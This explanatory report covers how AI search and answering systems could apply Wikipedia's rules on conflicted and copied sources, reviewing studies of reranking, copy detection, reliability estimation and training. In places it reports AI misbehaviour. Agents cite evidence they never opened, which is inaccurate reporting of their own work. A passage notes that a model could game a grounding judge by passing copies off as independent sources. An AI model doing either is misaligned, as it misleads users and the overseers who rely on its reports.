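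Failing to open pages can't fully explain the agents' mistakes, because in the drug company task the report itself includes the old wording, the new wording and the account's narrow focus. The agents' written reasons also matched the key facts better in the conflict-of-interest tasks than in any other category, so some agents seem to have recognised the problem and then chosen the wrong action.

The researchers also gave the agents hints about where to look. On the Wikipedia tasks, the share of necessary pages they opened rose by only three percentage points. The average decision score didn't change, and five of the eight models did worse. The paper concludes that the main difficulty on Wikipedia is reasoning, not finding the evidence. That conclusion is too strong, because the agents still left most of the evidence unread. A better test would give the agents the missing pages.

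Agents sometimes cited evidence they hadn't seen. In 14% to 24% of the Wikipedia runs, depending on the model, the agent's written reasons included details that were in neither the pages it had opened nor the researchers' list of facts. A person who relied on such an explanation would wrongly think somebody had checked the edit.

The test also uses a looser idea of a conflict of interest than Wikipedia does. An account that edits mostly about drugs could belong to a retired pharmacist with no connection to the company, who would have no conflict under Wikipedia's guideline for human editors. A careful reviewer could restore the mention of the fine without knowing whether the editor had a conflict, because the edit had removed a specific, sourced fact.

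### Does giving a model the written rule help?

Including Wikipedia's rules in a model's instructions may not avoid these problems. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with the neutrality policy on three models in use in 2024 (GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral Medium). The results are now mainly of historical interest because today's models are far more capable, but the experiment shows how a model can be given a rule and still apply it differently from the people who wrote it.

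The researchers showed the models 300 sentences from Wikipedia, half from before an editor changed them for not being neutral and half from after, and asked whether each was biased or neutral. Some prompts contained only a minimal definition of neutrality, some contained Wikipedia's guidelines, and some added an explanation of biased language. Half the prompts also included ten examples of editors' decisions.

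Accuracy with the best prompt was about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Supplying the policy made no statistically significant difference for any of the models. With every prompt, ChatGPT 3.5 called far too many sentences biased and Mistral Medium called too few. GPT-4's errors were balanced between the two kinds.

The models seemed to rely on loaded words. They did well on sentences with an obviously subjective word such as "brilliant", and poorly on biased sentences without one. One sentence said that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 objected that this presented an opinion as fact, although the sentence attributed the insult to the advertisement, as Wikipedia's rules require.

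A model that relies on loaded words to judge conflicted sources has a serious weakness. It could reject a properly attributed criticism and accept the phrase "negotiated agreement", which sounds neutral.

GPT-4 was better at rewriting biased sentences than at spotting them, but it changed too much. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words it took out. It also added more words than it deleted. When 147 members of the public compared GPT-4's rewrites with the editors' without knowing who had written them, they chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time. GPT-4 had also tidied the grammar and style, which may have influenced their choices.

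GPT-4 isn't always wrong when its edits differ from those of Wikipedia's editors. One sentence said that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. A Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which makes the claim stronger, while GPT-4 changed it to "claims to treat" in one of its versions. GPT-4's wording is closer to what Wikipedia's rules require when a business describes its own services.

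The comparison with Wikipedia's editors is therefore less reliable than it appears from the percentages. Each label comes from a single editor's decision, and the models saw one sentence without the rest of the article. Ashkinaze and colleagues say that a panel of Wikipedia editors would have been a better standard. For example, if experienced editors shown the same isolated sentences agreed with one another only 75% of the time, 64% would look much less bad.

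### Finding out which step failed

Suppose an AI system tells a buyer that "a university study found" the filter works well, but doesn't mention that Clearbrook paid for the study. The system may never have opened the page that names the funder. It may have read the page and trusted the result just as much as before. Or it may have trusted the result less but not said why. A reader can't tell from the answer alone which of these happened.

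A developer could find out by giving the system the same study in several versions and asking each time both for an answer and for the probability that the filter works as the study claims:

| Version of the study | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| An independent body paid, and the text names it | How far the system trusts the study when there is no conflict |
| Clearbrook paid, and the text names it | Whether the system lowers its estimate because of the conflict |
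| Clearbrook paid, but only a linked page names it | Whether the system looks for the funder |
| Clearbrook paid, the text names it, and the instructions require the answer to name the funder | Whether the system follows the rule on wording |

The developer should repeat this with many products and include claims that turn out to be true. Otherwise, a system that distrusted every company would appear to be good at noticing conflicts of interest.

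## How could the rules be built into retrieval and answering?

Language models are poor at noticing who gains from a claim, so a developer who wants a system to follow Wikipedia's rules has to turn them into a procedure. Seven steps would cover most of the rules on sources:

| Step | What it means for Clearbrook | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the draft answer into claims | Treat the 99%, the cartridge size and the founding date separately | Tested in audits of AI answers |
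| 2. Ask who gains from each claim | Clearbrook gains if buyers believe the 99%, but hardly from its founding date | Proposed; models do it badly with real advertisements |
| 3. Look for owners and funders | Open the university study and read its funding statement | Proposed; agents seldom open the pages they need |
| 4. Group pages that share one origin | Count the press release and the three trade sites as one source | Tested on news articles |
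| 5. Rank the sources for each claim | Put the consumer group's test first for lead removal | Ranking by type of source tested on 120 documents; ranking by conflict proposed |
| 6. Attribute the claim or leave it out | "Clearbrook advertises 99%" | Tested for sources that disagree, but not for sources with a stake |
| 7. Show the conflict to the reader | Write "paid for by Clearbrook" in the sentence, not behind a link | Proposed |

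Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, but apparently nobody has tested the whole sequence. Running the full sequence would also take time, because the system has to write a draft, split it into claims, and then search again for owners, funders and better evidence. A developer would probably run it only on claims that somebody could profit from.

### When does an answer owe the reader a disclosure?

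A citation can fully support a sentence and still leave out who paid for the source. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a way to find these omissions. The researchers, who work at Google, Sony and Intuit, take one question, one source and one answer at a time and ask:

- Does the source have a relationship with the subject that bears on the question (I)?
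- Does the answer adopt the source's claim (A)?
- Does the relationship affect how a reader should interpret the claim (M)?
- Does the answer disclose the relationship adequately (D)?

Each question gets a 1 for yes, a 0 for no, or a U if the available records don't settle it. The answer has left out something important if

I × A × M × (1 − D) = 1

Suppose an answer says that "a university study found" the filter works well. Clearbrook paid for the study (I = 1), the answer adopts the result (A = 1), and the payment matters to a buyer (M = 1). The answer doesn't disclose the payment (D = 0), so the product is 1 and the answer fails. Adding "in a test that Clearbrook paid for" changes D to 1 and the product to 0. Few buyers would doubt the cartridge size just because it came from the manufacturer, so M is 0 and that claim passes without a disclosure.

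The most useful part of the scheme is how it treats missing information. If the system can't tell whether Clearbrook pays a trade site, it leaves the case open rather than assuming the site is independent. Zhou and colleagues' strict version needs a definite answer to all four questions, so it settles only 16 of the 81 possible combinations. Their looser version stops as soon as one answer rules out an omission, and it settles 66. The looser version seems better for AI search, since a sentence that already names the funder needs no further investigation.

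After the audit, the system could approve the claim, add context, send the case to a reviewer or decline to answer. A buyer's chatbot has no reviewer, so when it can't resolve a case, it might have to tell the buyer something like "I couldn't find out who paid for this test."

Zhou and colleagues have so far run their program only on synthetic records in which the four judgments were already filled in. They showed that it applies the formula correctly, but not that people or models can make the judgments correctly from real web pages. The third question looks the hardest. For example, a trade site may earn most of its income from advertisements for water filters in general, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that matters to its article on Clearbrook.

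### Ranking by type of source

A reliability prior is a number expressing how far a system trusts a source before it reads the content. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave each document a prior according to its type and used it to rerank search results:

score = similarity × prior

Similarity measures how closely the document's text matches the question. The researchers set the priors by judgment and didn't learn them from data:

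| Type of source | Prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

The researchers tested the method with ten questions on 120 health documents. Ten of the documents contained false or misleading medical claims, which the researchers had planted and labelled as AI-generated or user-generated. For each question, the system took the 15 most similar documents, reordered them by score and kept the top five.

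Across the ten questions, relevant documents rose from 24 of the 50 top-five places to 36 (precision rose from 0.48 to 0.72). But planted documents fell only from 16 places to 14 (from 0.32 of the results to 0.28). The number of planted documents fell for four questions, stayed the same for four, and rose from one to two for each of the other two.

This is a weak defence against false documents, given that every planted document carried a label with a low prior. Reranking can also lift one poorly rated document above another. For example, a planted user post with a prior of 0.40 can overtake an honest page of unknown type with a prior of 0.35.

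The researchers defined relevance by topic, and a document's type does not indicate its topic. The gain in precision therefore probably reflects this particular collection, in which the more trusted types may have been on topic more often. The researchers call the results exploratory.

They also tested different gaps between the highest and lowest priors on four of the ten questions. A gap of 0.25 raised precision only from 0.50 to 0.55, while gaps of 0.65 and 0.89 both raised it to 0.80. The exact priors may therefore matter less than a wide enough gap, though four questions are weak evidence.

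False labels are a more serious problem. Suppose a language model writes a false article with a similarity of 0.85. With an accurate label, it scores 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.26, but if its publisher labels it as a peer-reviewed paper, it scores 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge this weakness, and one of their charts shows that documents with falsely raised labels were harder to suppress.

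In their experiment, each document came with its label. On the open web, a system has to infer the type from signs that the publisher mostly controls, such as the layout or the site's description of itself. A web address is harder to fake, but it identifies the website and not the kind of article, so Clearbrook's sponsored article could easily get the magazine's prior of 0.75.

A more drastic option is to search only approved sources. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), a service can trust the sources in a curated collection, but the collection can't cover every question. The collection might include the consumer group's test of Clearbrook's filter, but it would probably contain nothing on most small products.

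### Why the type of source isn't enough

Even with accurate labels, a prior based on source type can rank the seller above the independent tester. The product page closely matches a question about lead removal because Clearbrook wrote it for people with that question. Suppose its similarity is 0.90 and the consumer group's is 0.78. If the system treats both pages as organisation reports, with a prior of 0.70, the product page scores 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 and the consumer group's test scores 0.78 × 0.70 = 0.55.

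A developer could add a third number, which depends on the source's relation to the claim:

score = similarity × prior × conflict factor

The factor would be 1 for a source with no stake in the claim and lower for one with a stake. The table uses 0.4 as an illustration, and assumes that the university test appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and has a similarity of 0.80:

| Document | Similarity | Prior | Score without the factor | Score with the factor |
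|---|---|---|---|---|
| University test that Clearbrook paid for | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Product page | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Consumer group's test | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The factor moves the only independent test from below both of Clearbrook's documents to first place. It applies only to claims about performance, so the product page keeps its full score as a source for the company's founding date. This follows Wikipedia's practice of judging a source's reliability for each claim.

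Nobody has measured what the factor should be. It should probably differ between fields, since industry funding seems to bias conclusions far more in research on meat than in trials of drugs and devices. It should also vary among the things Clearbrook has paid for. University researchers who take a company's money still have their own reputations to protect, so their measurement deserves more weight than an advertisement.

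D'Ignazi and colleagues' program predicts a prior for each site from editing behaviour. A system using these priors would still need a conflict factor, because each prior covers the whole site, including claims on the site about its owner's products.

A low score also shouldn't exclude the product page. If the system keeps only its top five documents, the page could be dropped, and the buyer wouldn't learn from the answer that Clearbrook advertises a higher figure than the independent test measured. The developer could avoid this by reserving one of the five places for the company's own account.

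### The cost of counting copies

Suppose a buyer starts with even odds that the filter really removes 99% of lead, and thinks each page that says so should double those odds. The press release and the three trade sites then multiply them by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If the buyer treats the four pages as one origin, the odds only double. Now add the consumer group's contrary test, and suppose it counts ten to one against the claim:

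| | Four separate sources | One origin |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the 99% after the four pages | 16 to 1, or 94% | 2 to 1, or 67% |
| Belief after the contrary test | 16 to 10, or 62% | 2 to 10, or 17% |

From the same documents, the buyer would conclude that the claim is probably true using one method and probably false using the other. Even doubling the odds once gives Clearbrook's release too much weight, since a company would likely advertise the 99% whether or not it was true. If the buyer gives the release no weight, the final odds are 1 to 10, or about 9%.

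Copying is common in the material that AI systems read. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy at another outlet. That figure misses many copies because their partners weren't in the sample, but it also includes some false matches. Of the 150 linked pairs that the researchers classified, 18% shared only standard text, such as a login page. The real copies came mostly from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner and syndicated material.

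An answer's citations can also include several copies of one source. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, an AI search assistant made by Tencent, where some of the researchers work. All the answers had passed an automatic correctness check, but 33.2% cited several pages that went back to the same origin. A reader would have had good reason to think those pages were separate sources that agreed.

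Metales and colleagues tested whether telling a model about the copying solves the problem. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, presented them in news reports and asked four models, all from 2025 or earlier, whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies with a note that they are one source |
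|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The increase from one report to three copies was statistically significant only for the two smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly every claim from a single report. The note made no significant difference to the smaller models, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject too much. With the note, Pro accepted fewer false claims than it did from a single report, and it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim instead of using it to count sources.

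*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) similarly reports that an instruction about repeated evidence can weaken evidence that isn't a copy. In earlier work it cites, the loss was between 0.04 and 0.12 in log-odds. At worst, this would turn odds of ten to one into about nine to one, a small loss if the instruction stops a model from counting copies as separate evidence. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's response shows that the loss can be much larger.

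### Removing copies before the model reads them

It is safer to group the copies first and show the model one page from each group. Exact or lightly edited copies are easy to find. Metales and colleagues' program, which compares runs of five words, linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals. But when three language models each reworded 200 articles, the program linked none of the 600 rewrites.

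Names and figures usually survive a rewrite, so the researchers also measured how many of a later article's names, dates, figures and quotations are new:

novelty = items missing from the earlier article / all items in the later article

They treat the later article as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. Suppose a trade site's article on the filter contains ten such items, and eight of them are in Clearbrook's press release. Its novelty is 2/10 = 0.2, so it counts as a copy. If the consumer group's report also has ten items and seven are new, its novelty is 0.7 and it counts as separate.

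This test caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 articles that had reported the same event independently. But it caught only 17% of the articles that human journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. A trade site that added a quotation from a retailer and some background on water pipes might pass as a separate source, even if its only evidence for the 99% was the press release.

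The researchers then inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and had the models judge them. When phi4 saw every article, it accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. When it saw one article per group, it accepted 9% of those spread by copying and 14% of those spread by rewriting, but 34% if the rewriter had invented details to make the articles look independent. Its acceptance of true claims also fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved by similar amounts on false claims, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

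Merely requiring two separate origins works much less well. If a program catches each copy 92% of the time, it will miss at least one of ten copies in 57% of cases (1 − 0.92¹⁰), and the missed copy will pass for a second source. Someone could beat this rule just by publishing more copies.

Comparing texts also can't expose people who coordinate without copying. Clearbrook could pay two bloggers to write different articles that both praise the filter. A system would find the connection only by looking for who paid them, and it probably wouldn't find it if neither blogger disclosed the payment.

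### Estimating reliability from agreement

Instead of setting priors by hand, a system can estimate how reliable sources are from how often they agree. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do this in a loop:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. Answer a set of test questions from each source separately.
3. For each question, treat the answer with the most weight behind it as correct.
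4. Set each source's reliability, w, to the share of its answers that match, ignoring questions it can't answer.
5. Give each source a new weight, v = N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeat from the third step until the weights settle.

One of their questions asked when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* began. Two of six sources said November 2018, one said November 2017, and three had no answer. A simple majority vote would give 2018, which is wrong. The method had estimated the reliability of the two wrong sources at 0.26 and 0.32, and the correct one at 0.89. The formula gives the wrong answer a weight of 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and the right one a weight of 4.34.

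The method did better than majority voting in simulations, especially when most sources were usually wrong. Its estimates for three real sources were also close to the share of their statements that fact-checkers or the researchers had found true:

| Source | Estimated reliability | Actual share of true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| News account on X | 0.660 | 0.738 |

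Taking source reliability into account needn't be slow either. With 1,000 simulated sources, the model processed 99.1% less text when it consulted only the four most reliable sources that had relevant information. Accuracy fell only from 0.780 to 0.768.

But the loop works well only if sources make mistakes independently. Most of the pages about Clearbrook's filter repeat the 99%, so the first round would treat that figure as correct and the consumer group's 82% as an error. The next round would give the group less weight and the pages repeating the 99% more. The real-world test used public claims that many news outlets had covered, and Hwang and colleagues say the method is hard to apply to specialised topics with few sources to compare.

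Older database research offers a partial solution. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) points out that independent sources often share true values but rarely share false ones. If Clearbrook's release gives the wrong founding year and three trade sites repeat it, the sites probably copied it. *Data Fusion* (2015) reports that detecting copying significantly improved accuracy in a case study. The method needs many shared facts to compare, though, and eight documents about one filter may not contain enough mistakes to reveal the copying.

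### Handling evidence that clashes

When independent sources disagree, the system has to decide what to tell the reader. Cattan and colleagues found that models handle disagreement better if they first identify the type of conflict. The improvement was greatest for conflicting opinions and research results. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave only one view or strongly favoured one. But asking it to identify the type first made its answers slightly worse when the documents agreed, and the best model tested identified the type correctly only 65% of the time.

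A developer could just as easily ask the model who gains from each claim before it answers. Nobody seems to have tested this in a search system, but Wu and colleagues found a modest effect of the same kind when they added a sentence about incentives to their prompts. To follow Wikipedia's rules, the model would also have to replace the neutral summary that Cattan and colleagues prescribe with something more like this: "A consumer group that bought the filter itself measured 82%. Clearbrook, which sells the filter, advertises 99%."

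Other methods try to choose the right document or train the model to do so. *ConflictRAG* (2026) ranks documents that contradict each other by authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency. The paper warns that consistency can favour an incorrect majority, and reports that using it added only 2.1% to accuracy. A developer worried about copied press releases could therefore drop consistency and lose little accuracy.

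*Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) adds a step before the main model answers, in which a small trained model writes a report on contradictions. The small model compares the retrieved documents with what the main model remembers, so this is unlikely to help with a new product that the main model has never encountered.

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) also compares the model's memory with retrieved text, and trains the model to say "I don't know" when neither contains the answer. That would help a buyer when the search finds nothing useful. But if the search finds only Clearbrook's release and the copies, the retrieved text seems to contain an answer, so the model would probably give it.

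Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, change how the model chooses each word:

z = z(all documents) + ε × (z(most confident) − z(least confident))

Here z is the set of scores the model gives to possible next words (or parts of words). The formula moves these scores towards the document that makes the model most confident in its answer and away from the one that makes it least confident. The size of ε depends on how far apart the two are. Confidence is a poor guide to a source's independence, because a claim like "removes 99% of lead" answers the buyer's question directly, whoever makes it.

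Zhao and colleagues come closest to Wikipedia's approach. Their judge, itself a language model, looks at an answer's central claim and the documents behind it, and stops at the first check that the answer fails:

1. The claim cites a relevant document.
2. At least two cited sources support it.
3. Those sources have at least two independent origins.
4. The answer doesn't miss a disagreement between sources.
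5. The answer doesn't overstate or understate what sources agree on, or it names the sources that disagree.
6. If they disagree, the answer weighs their authority, recency and internal consistency.

The answer's label is the number of the check it failed, or 7 if it passed them all. The researchers then trained a search assistant to get higher labels from a small judge model, and had a stronger model rate the results.

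The methods differ too much to compare directly, but each improved on its own baseline:

| Method | What the researchers measured | Baseline | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the type of conflict first (Cattan and colleagues) | Answers that treated conflicting opinions as prescribed | 36% | 73% |
| Report on contradictions (*Rethinking All Evidence*) | Exact answers to one set of real search questions, compared with the best rival method | 59.7% | 63.9% |
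| Training to weigh evidence and abstain (Shin and colleagues) | Combined score for answering and abstaining with two models, compared with the best rival method | 0.465 and 0.524 | 0.545 and 0.604 |
| Choosing words by confidence (Li and colleagues) | Correct answers from five conflicting documents, with three models | 11% to 18% | 17% to 21% |
| Training on grounding labels (Zhao and colleagues) | Average label from 1 to 7 | 2.83 | 4.19 |

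Li and colleagues deliberately made their test hard. They used invented facts about companies and mixed one correct document with outdated, false and irrelevant ones. With ten documents instead of five, accuracy was only 12% to 13% even with their method. The models were small, so the best current systems may do much better.

Zhao and colleagues' labels measure how well an answer uses its documents. Correctness was not a factor in the labels or the training. Zhao and colleagues also point out that if all the retrieved documents share one origin, an honest answer can get label 3 at most. A model in training could then earn a higher label only by presenting copies as separate sources without the judge noticing.

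Their third check also tests whether sources are independent of one another, but not whether they are independent of the seller. Clearbrook's press release and the university test would probably count as two origins, even though the company paid for both. A developer could fix this by adding a check that at least one origin has no stake in the claim. The change would be small, but the judge would need information on who paid for each source.

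### What Wikimedia offers to companies that reuse its content

AI developers who use Wikipedia's text can also get data about its references. Wikimedia Enterprise, the service that supplies Wikipedia's content to companies, provides each reference as a separate record with details such as its title, web address and the date an editor last opened it. Each record links to the paragraph that cites the reference, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models*. A developer could use these links to find which paragraphs of an article cite its subject's own website.

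The service also gives each article a reference need score and a reference risk score that combines the quality of all its references. Entries in Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker, show that both scores are in use.

The risk score is easy to misread because it depends partly on how long websites' citations tend to survive in articles. Wikimedia Enterprise's sample article scores 0.74, which doesn't mean that 74% of its citations are to deprecated sources. The score can't be on the same scale as the charts Wikimedia Enterprise illustrates it with, in which the share of risky citations stays below 1%.

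Wikimedia Enterprise also reports whether an article is protected from changes by some editors, how experienced the latest editor is, and a model's estimate of how likely the latest change is to be undone. In its sample data for the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics, the latest change came from an editor with 1,632 edits, and the model gave it a 72% chance of being undone. A search system could use an earlier version of an article when that estimate is high. But none of the editor data Wikimedia Enterprise describes shows whether anyone was paying for the edit.

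Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* says that the signals are not filters, rankings or value judgements. It leaves filtering, ranking and judging to the companies that use the data, so two AI systems could get the same signals for an article and treat it differently.

The perennial sources list would be an obvious addition. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Serialize the enwiki perennial sources list to create data on reference quality* proposes turning the list into data that others can reuse, but the task is still open. Wikimedia's *WikiSignals.org*, a 2026 description of a separate project, says that the list isn't machine-readable and covers only a few hundred websites. WikiSignals gathers information on more than 70,000 websites, including their traffic, registration dates and reliability ratings from inside and outside Wikipedia.

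A recent registration date could help a system spot a trade site set up just before Clearbrook launched its filter, but it wouldn't show who paid for the university test.

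## Could the rules be built into training?

A developer could also train the model to be careful with a seller's claims before any reranking or checking. Waiting for better models may not be enough. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, for figures such as a country's ratio of teachers to pupils in a given year. They then told each model that a named news site gave a different figure, and asked again. The models moved about as far towards an unreliable site's figure as towards a reliable one's. A site's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, but both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

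The four main ways to train a model to handle conflicted sources better are choosing what it reads, labelling the text by origin, teaching it from past disputes, and training it on written rules.

### Choosing what the model reads

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta used Wikipedia's citations to select training text. Two-thirds of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from pages picked at random, and discarded the Common Crawl pages it didn't classify as references.

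Wikipedia's editors therefore influenced what the models were trained on, although Meta never copied their ratings. But another 15% of the text came from C4, a separate collection of web pages that its makers had filtered mostly by rules of thumb, such as whether a page contained punctuation marks. A press release that failed Meta's classifier could still enter the training data through C4.

The classifier is also a poor way to detect a conflict of interest. Editors cite company websites for routine facts, so a page like Clearbrook's could easily count as a good example. An editor who cites the page for the cartridge's size vouches only for that fact, but the model reads the whole page, including the 99% claim.

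Developers disclose little about their filters. Touvron and colleagues noted in 2023 that most other models relied on private or undocumented data. Some developers that have described their methods have moved from selecting text that resembles Wikipedia towards scoring text with a language model. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta's later Llama 3 among the projects that used a language model to judge qualities such as whether a text is educational.

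The open dataset FineWeb-Edu shows how this works. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model rated 410,000 web samples from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational). A simpler program learned to predict these ratings, and the dataset keeps only pages whose predicted rating rounds to 3 or higher. A clear and thorough report of the university test might score well even though Clearbrook paid for it, while the consumer group's bare table of results might not.

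Critics of such filters have mostly raised other problems. Gao and colleagues point out that running a large model over a whole training set takes a lot of computing power, and that it is unclear whether this improves the trained model more than using the same power for training would. They also cite research showing that a quality filter changes the mix of subjects. A filter that selects for encyclopedic or educational pages could leave a model knowing less about ordinary products, the subject on which sellers' claims matter most.

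### Labelling text by its origin

A developer can keep a seller's page in the training data and tell the model where the page came from. Gao and colleagues put each page's web address in front of its text for the first 90% of training, and had the model predict only the text. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

They compared several labels on a model with 1.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The scores are averages over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning:

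| Label in front of each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| The website's address | 56.7 |
| Only the ending of the address, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| A random string standing for each address | 56.7 |
| A short topic written by a language model | 56.6 |

A model trained on unlabelled text needed 50% more of it to reach 56.7. But random strings worked as well as real addresses, so the benefit came from knowing which pages belonged together rather than from recognising a respected name. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to prioritise useful sources, or may just have organised the text better without learning anything about its quality. Their tests don't show which explanation is right.

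The addresses did affect answers later. On one set of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses could also improve its answers. Even a false label can therefore change what a model writes, which is a risk if sellers can influence the labels.

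Wikipedia's five ratings may be too coarse to use as labels. Fan and colleagues found that putting a detailed quality score before each page let a model reach a given level of performance with 40% less training text, while rounding the score to three values made no noticeable difference compared with using no score. They measured general ability, though, so a coarse label might still teach a model something about sources.

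Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial grammars, labels made models worse at inferring hidden context from short prompts. A model trained with the funder's name above every study might get worse at inferring who funded a study when the name is missing.

#### Can a model remember where it read something?

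In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model cite its own training documents. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document an identifier. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on all the documents, then used half of them to teach it to answer questions with citations. They tested it on the other half.

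When the model answered correctly, its first choice of document was right 47% of the time. Reaching that rate required repeating the document's identifier after every sentence, which lengthened the training text by about 80%. Putting the identifier only at the beginning or end worked poorly, unless the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it. The researchers also had to show the model several versions of each document with the sentences shuffled.

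Each fact appeared in only one document, whereas Clearbrook's 99% figure appears in at least five. To save money, Khalifa and colleagues suggest attaching identifiers only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. This would be the wrong choice for conflicted sources, because a buyer most needs to know a claim's source when that source is the seller.

*DebugLM* (2026) takes a less demanding approach and teaches a model to name the dataset behind its behaviour instead of the individual document. If a developer kept press releases in a separate dataset, such a model might reveal when an answer drew on them.

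#### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

The most relevant experiment is by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. It had two stages:

1. The model read statements linking made-up names to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which stood for its source. The model also read separate questions and answers about the same names. These always agreed with one source's statements (xyz was a queen) and never with the other's.
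2. The model read new statements from both sources, without any questions and answers to check them against.

The model then learned more from the source that had been right before. The effect was small, but it appeared without any instruction about trust and was stronger in larger models. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with two invented news outlets that described the same chatbots differently. After training, the model repeated the version from the outlet that had more often matched the other evidence.

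A model that learns trust this way can trust a source too much. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the good source right 95% of the time instead of always, the model absorbed the good source's false statements more than the bad source's true ones. In one test, the model also learned more from a source it had never encountered than from the one with a perfect record, which the researchers couldn't explain. If that happened with real websites, a seller could benefit from setting up a new trade site for each product.

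A source's record also depends on what else is in the training data, so copied press releases could mislead a model in training as they mislead a system that estimates reliability from agreement. None of these experiments tested whether a model would trust a source less because the source had something to gain.

### Learning from past disputes

Wikipedia's editors have already judged thousands of sources, and a developer could train a model on their decisions. The easiest way is to use only the ratings, as D'Ignazi and colleagues did for the program that predicts ratings from edits. They combined 178 generally unreliable, 125 deprecated and 569 blacklisted web domains into one unreliable group.

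Blacklisted domains therefore made up 65% of the "unreliable" examples. Since editors blacklist sites mainly for spam, a language model trained on the same labels could score well largely by learning to recognise spam. The labels also exclude the 137 domains on which editors had reached no consensus, so the model would not learn that editors sometimes fail to agree.

The discussions on the reliable sources noticeboard contain much more. A training example based on one could look like this, with an invented dispute about the university test:

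| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Clearbrook's filter removes 99% of lead |
| Source | The university's report, including its funding statement |
| Stake | Clearbrook paid for the test and sells the filter |
| Reasons to cite it | Qualified researchers took the measurement and published their method |
| Reasons not to | It is a single study, and a test by a group that bought the filter itself found 82% |
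| Decision | Cite it, but name the funder in the sentence |
| Dissent | Two of seven editors would leave it out until somebody repeats the test |
| Date | March 2026 |

A model trained on the reasons for the decision could apply them to other sources, checking who paid for a test and whether anyone independent has repeated it. The verdict alone could teach it only how to treat this report, or perhaps this university. Reasons can also show that a verdict is weak. For instance, training a model only on the rating of the German tabloid Bild would leave out the objection that some of the evidence concerned privacy, not accuracy.

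The model should be less certain about a five-to-two decision than a unanimous one, and the dissent often describes the exception that matters in the next case. A single rating per source also hides differences between claims. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes this limit in existing tests of how models judge sources.

#### Turning disputes into rewards

A developer could turn each example into pairs of answers, one to encourage and one to discourage. Shin and colleagues built such pairs to teach a model when to say "I don't know". When neither the model's memory nor the retrieved text contained the answer, they discouraged even a correct answer, because it could only be a lucky guess.

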